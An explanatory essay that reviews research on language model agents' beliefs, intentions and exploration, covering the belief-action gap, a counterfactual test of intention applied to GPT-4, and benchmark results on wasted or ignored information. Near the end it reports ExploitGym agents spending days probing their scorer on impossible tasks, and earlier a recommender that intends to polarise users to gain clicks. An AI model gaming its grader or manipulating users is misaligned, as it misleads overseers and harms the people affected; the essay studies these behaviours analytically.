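*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) separates the two kinds of mistake for the same model. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it is in a place where going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and a 20% chance that the values are reversed. Going right is worth 0.8 on average and going up is worth 0.2, so an agent that goes up loses 0.6 by acting against its own beliefs. This loss is the belief-action gap. If the agent knew where it was, it could always get 1, which is 0.2 more than going right gives on average. This 0.2 is the value of perfect information.

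Okcu and colleagues estimated a language model's beliefs with probes and its values from its choices, over 3,194 moves on a grid with a key and a door. The average belief-action gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning first, and 0.268 after it reasoned. The probes recovered the grid less precisely after reasoning, so the gap did not shrink simply because the model formed a clearer view of its position. In three examples of failure, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in new positions, even after reasoning.

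### What the agent was trying to do

A model might fetch a useless key because its goal is to have the key, or out of habit. Ward and colleagues offer a definition for telling which outcomes an agent acts to bring about. Under it, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

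Formally, an agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The right side is the agent's expected utility from the alternative policy if the variables in Y behaved as they would under π. Y can contain several outcomes, because people often act for several reasons. Y must also be as small as possible, to exclude side effects. The expectations come from the agent's own model of the world, so an agent can't intend an outcome it doesn't believe it can influence.

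Intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, which is a directed path from the decision through the outcome to the utility. The two can differ once the model's probabilities and utilities are specified, because an incentive concerns what an optimal agent could gain or lose through a variable, while intention concerns why the agent chose its policy.

In the version with two posts, the recommender started with a polarising post, which made 60% of users extreme after the first click. It averaged 1.04 clicks, compared with 1 for two calm posts. If users were certain to change in the same way after a calm first post, starting with the calm post would get 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.24 clicks. The recommender would then no longer need the polarising post, so it intended to change users' opinions.

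In the single-post version, the polarising post changed the user's opinion before the click and got 0.66 clicks. If users' opinions were certain to change in the same way after a calm post, the calm post would get only 0.44 clicks, so the recommender would still show the polarising one. Under the definition, the recommender therefore did not intend to change the user's opinion, even though most of its clicks came from users whom the post had made extreme. The definition can miss an intention when the same action both causes an outcome and takes advantage of it.

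Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that we can test without knowing the agent's goal. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with the first definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

Researchers have applied the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a game in which some agents learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. When the coin was directly in front of such an agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

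They also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

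The test gave a strange result when the user asked for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Since its behaviour changed when the outcome was guaranteed, by the test's standard GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, which is hard to avoid when the only way to change a model's situation is to change its prompt. These are also single conversations with a model from 2023, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how often it works.

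We could apply the same test to the useless key by giving the model the key at the start and checking whether it still goes to the square where the key used to be. If it does, it was not trying to get the key.

### Errors in newer models

Newer models still sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate the value of information. In *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), five models search for the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory, with 60 noisy measurements available. Each measurement can test a new candidate or retest a promising one. On an artificial set of candidates, the two simple scripted strategies that had no inside information used 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats.

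| Model | Share of repeats | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simplest script | 24% | 7.87 |

The best candidate was worth 8.76. Three models kept repeating measurements long after this stopped being useful, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose a candidate that it had measured only once. The comparison slightly favours the simplest script, because the researchers chose its number of repeats after seeing which worked best. The results also varied with the problem. On data from a real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol did better than that script, though the difference may be due to chance.

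Some of these errors happened because the models had too few ideas for what to test next, not because they failed to use an ability. The three models that repeated too much did so less when the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates, and two of them chose much better candidates on the real protein. An analyst who drew "test a new candidate" as a single available action would have missed that the model first has to think of one.

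Agents can also ignore information they have seen. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In AppWorld, more than 90% of attempts displayed documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but agents used it in fewer than 7%. The researchers attribute this to a lack of curiosity about unexpected information. Some agents may instead have seen using the solution as cheating, in which case they were pursuing a goal that the diagram leaves out.

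In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to learn which of two other agents was better at a job. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, even when it was the worse one. We also can't rely on what models say about their plans. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their recorded reasoning, but how strongly they intended to explore did not track how much information they gained.

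These errors may not disappear as models improve. Everitt and his co-authors tested eight models and found no strong link between ability and goal-directedness. Two of the newer models came closest to full goal-directedness, but GPT-4o, which was better than most at building towers to order, made poor use of that skill. Training may even make models explore less. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) notes that developers typically train agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, and *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks can make agents worse at exploring.

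The ExploitGym agents are evidence against this, since they spent days investigating their scorer. Many of them had impossible tasks, so they couldn't get a good score in the ordinary way. Agents may ignore a useful option when they have a familiar way to proceed, and search hard for one when they don't. That would fit both sets of results, but the models and tasks were too different for us to be sure.

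If we are trying to rule out harm, it is fairly safe to assume that a model will use every option that serves its goal, because a model that ignores some of them will do less than we predicted. The useless key shows that this assumption isn't a complete safeguard. The assumption is riskier when we rely on the model to use an option. In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the human because it can learn something useful from the human's decision. A model that measures a block once when it could measure it four times may not wait for that information.
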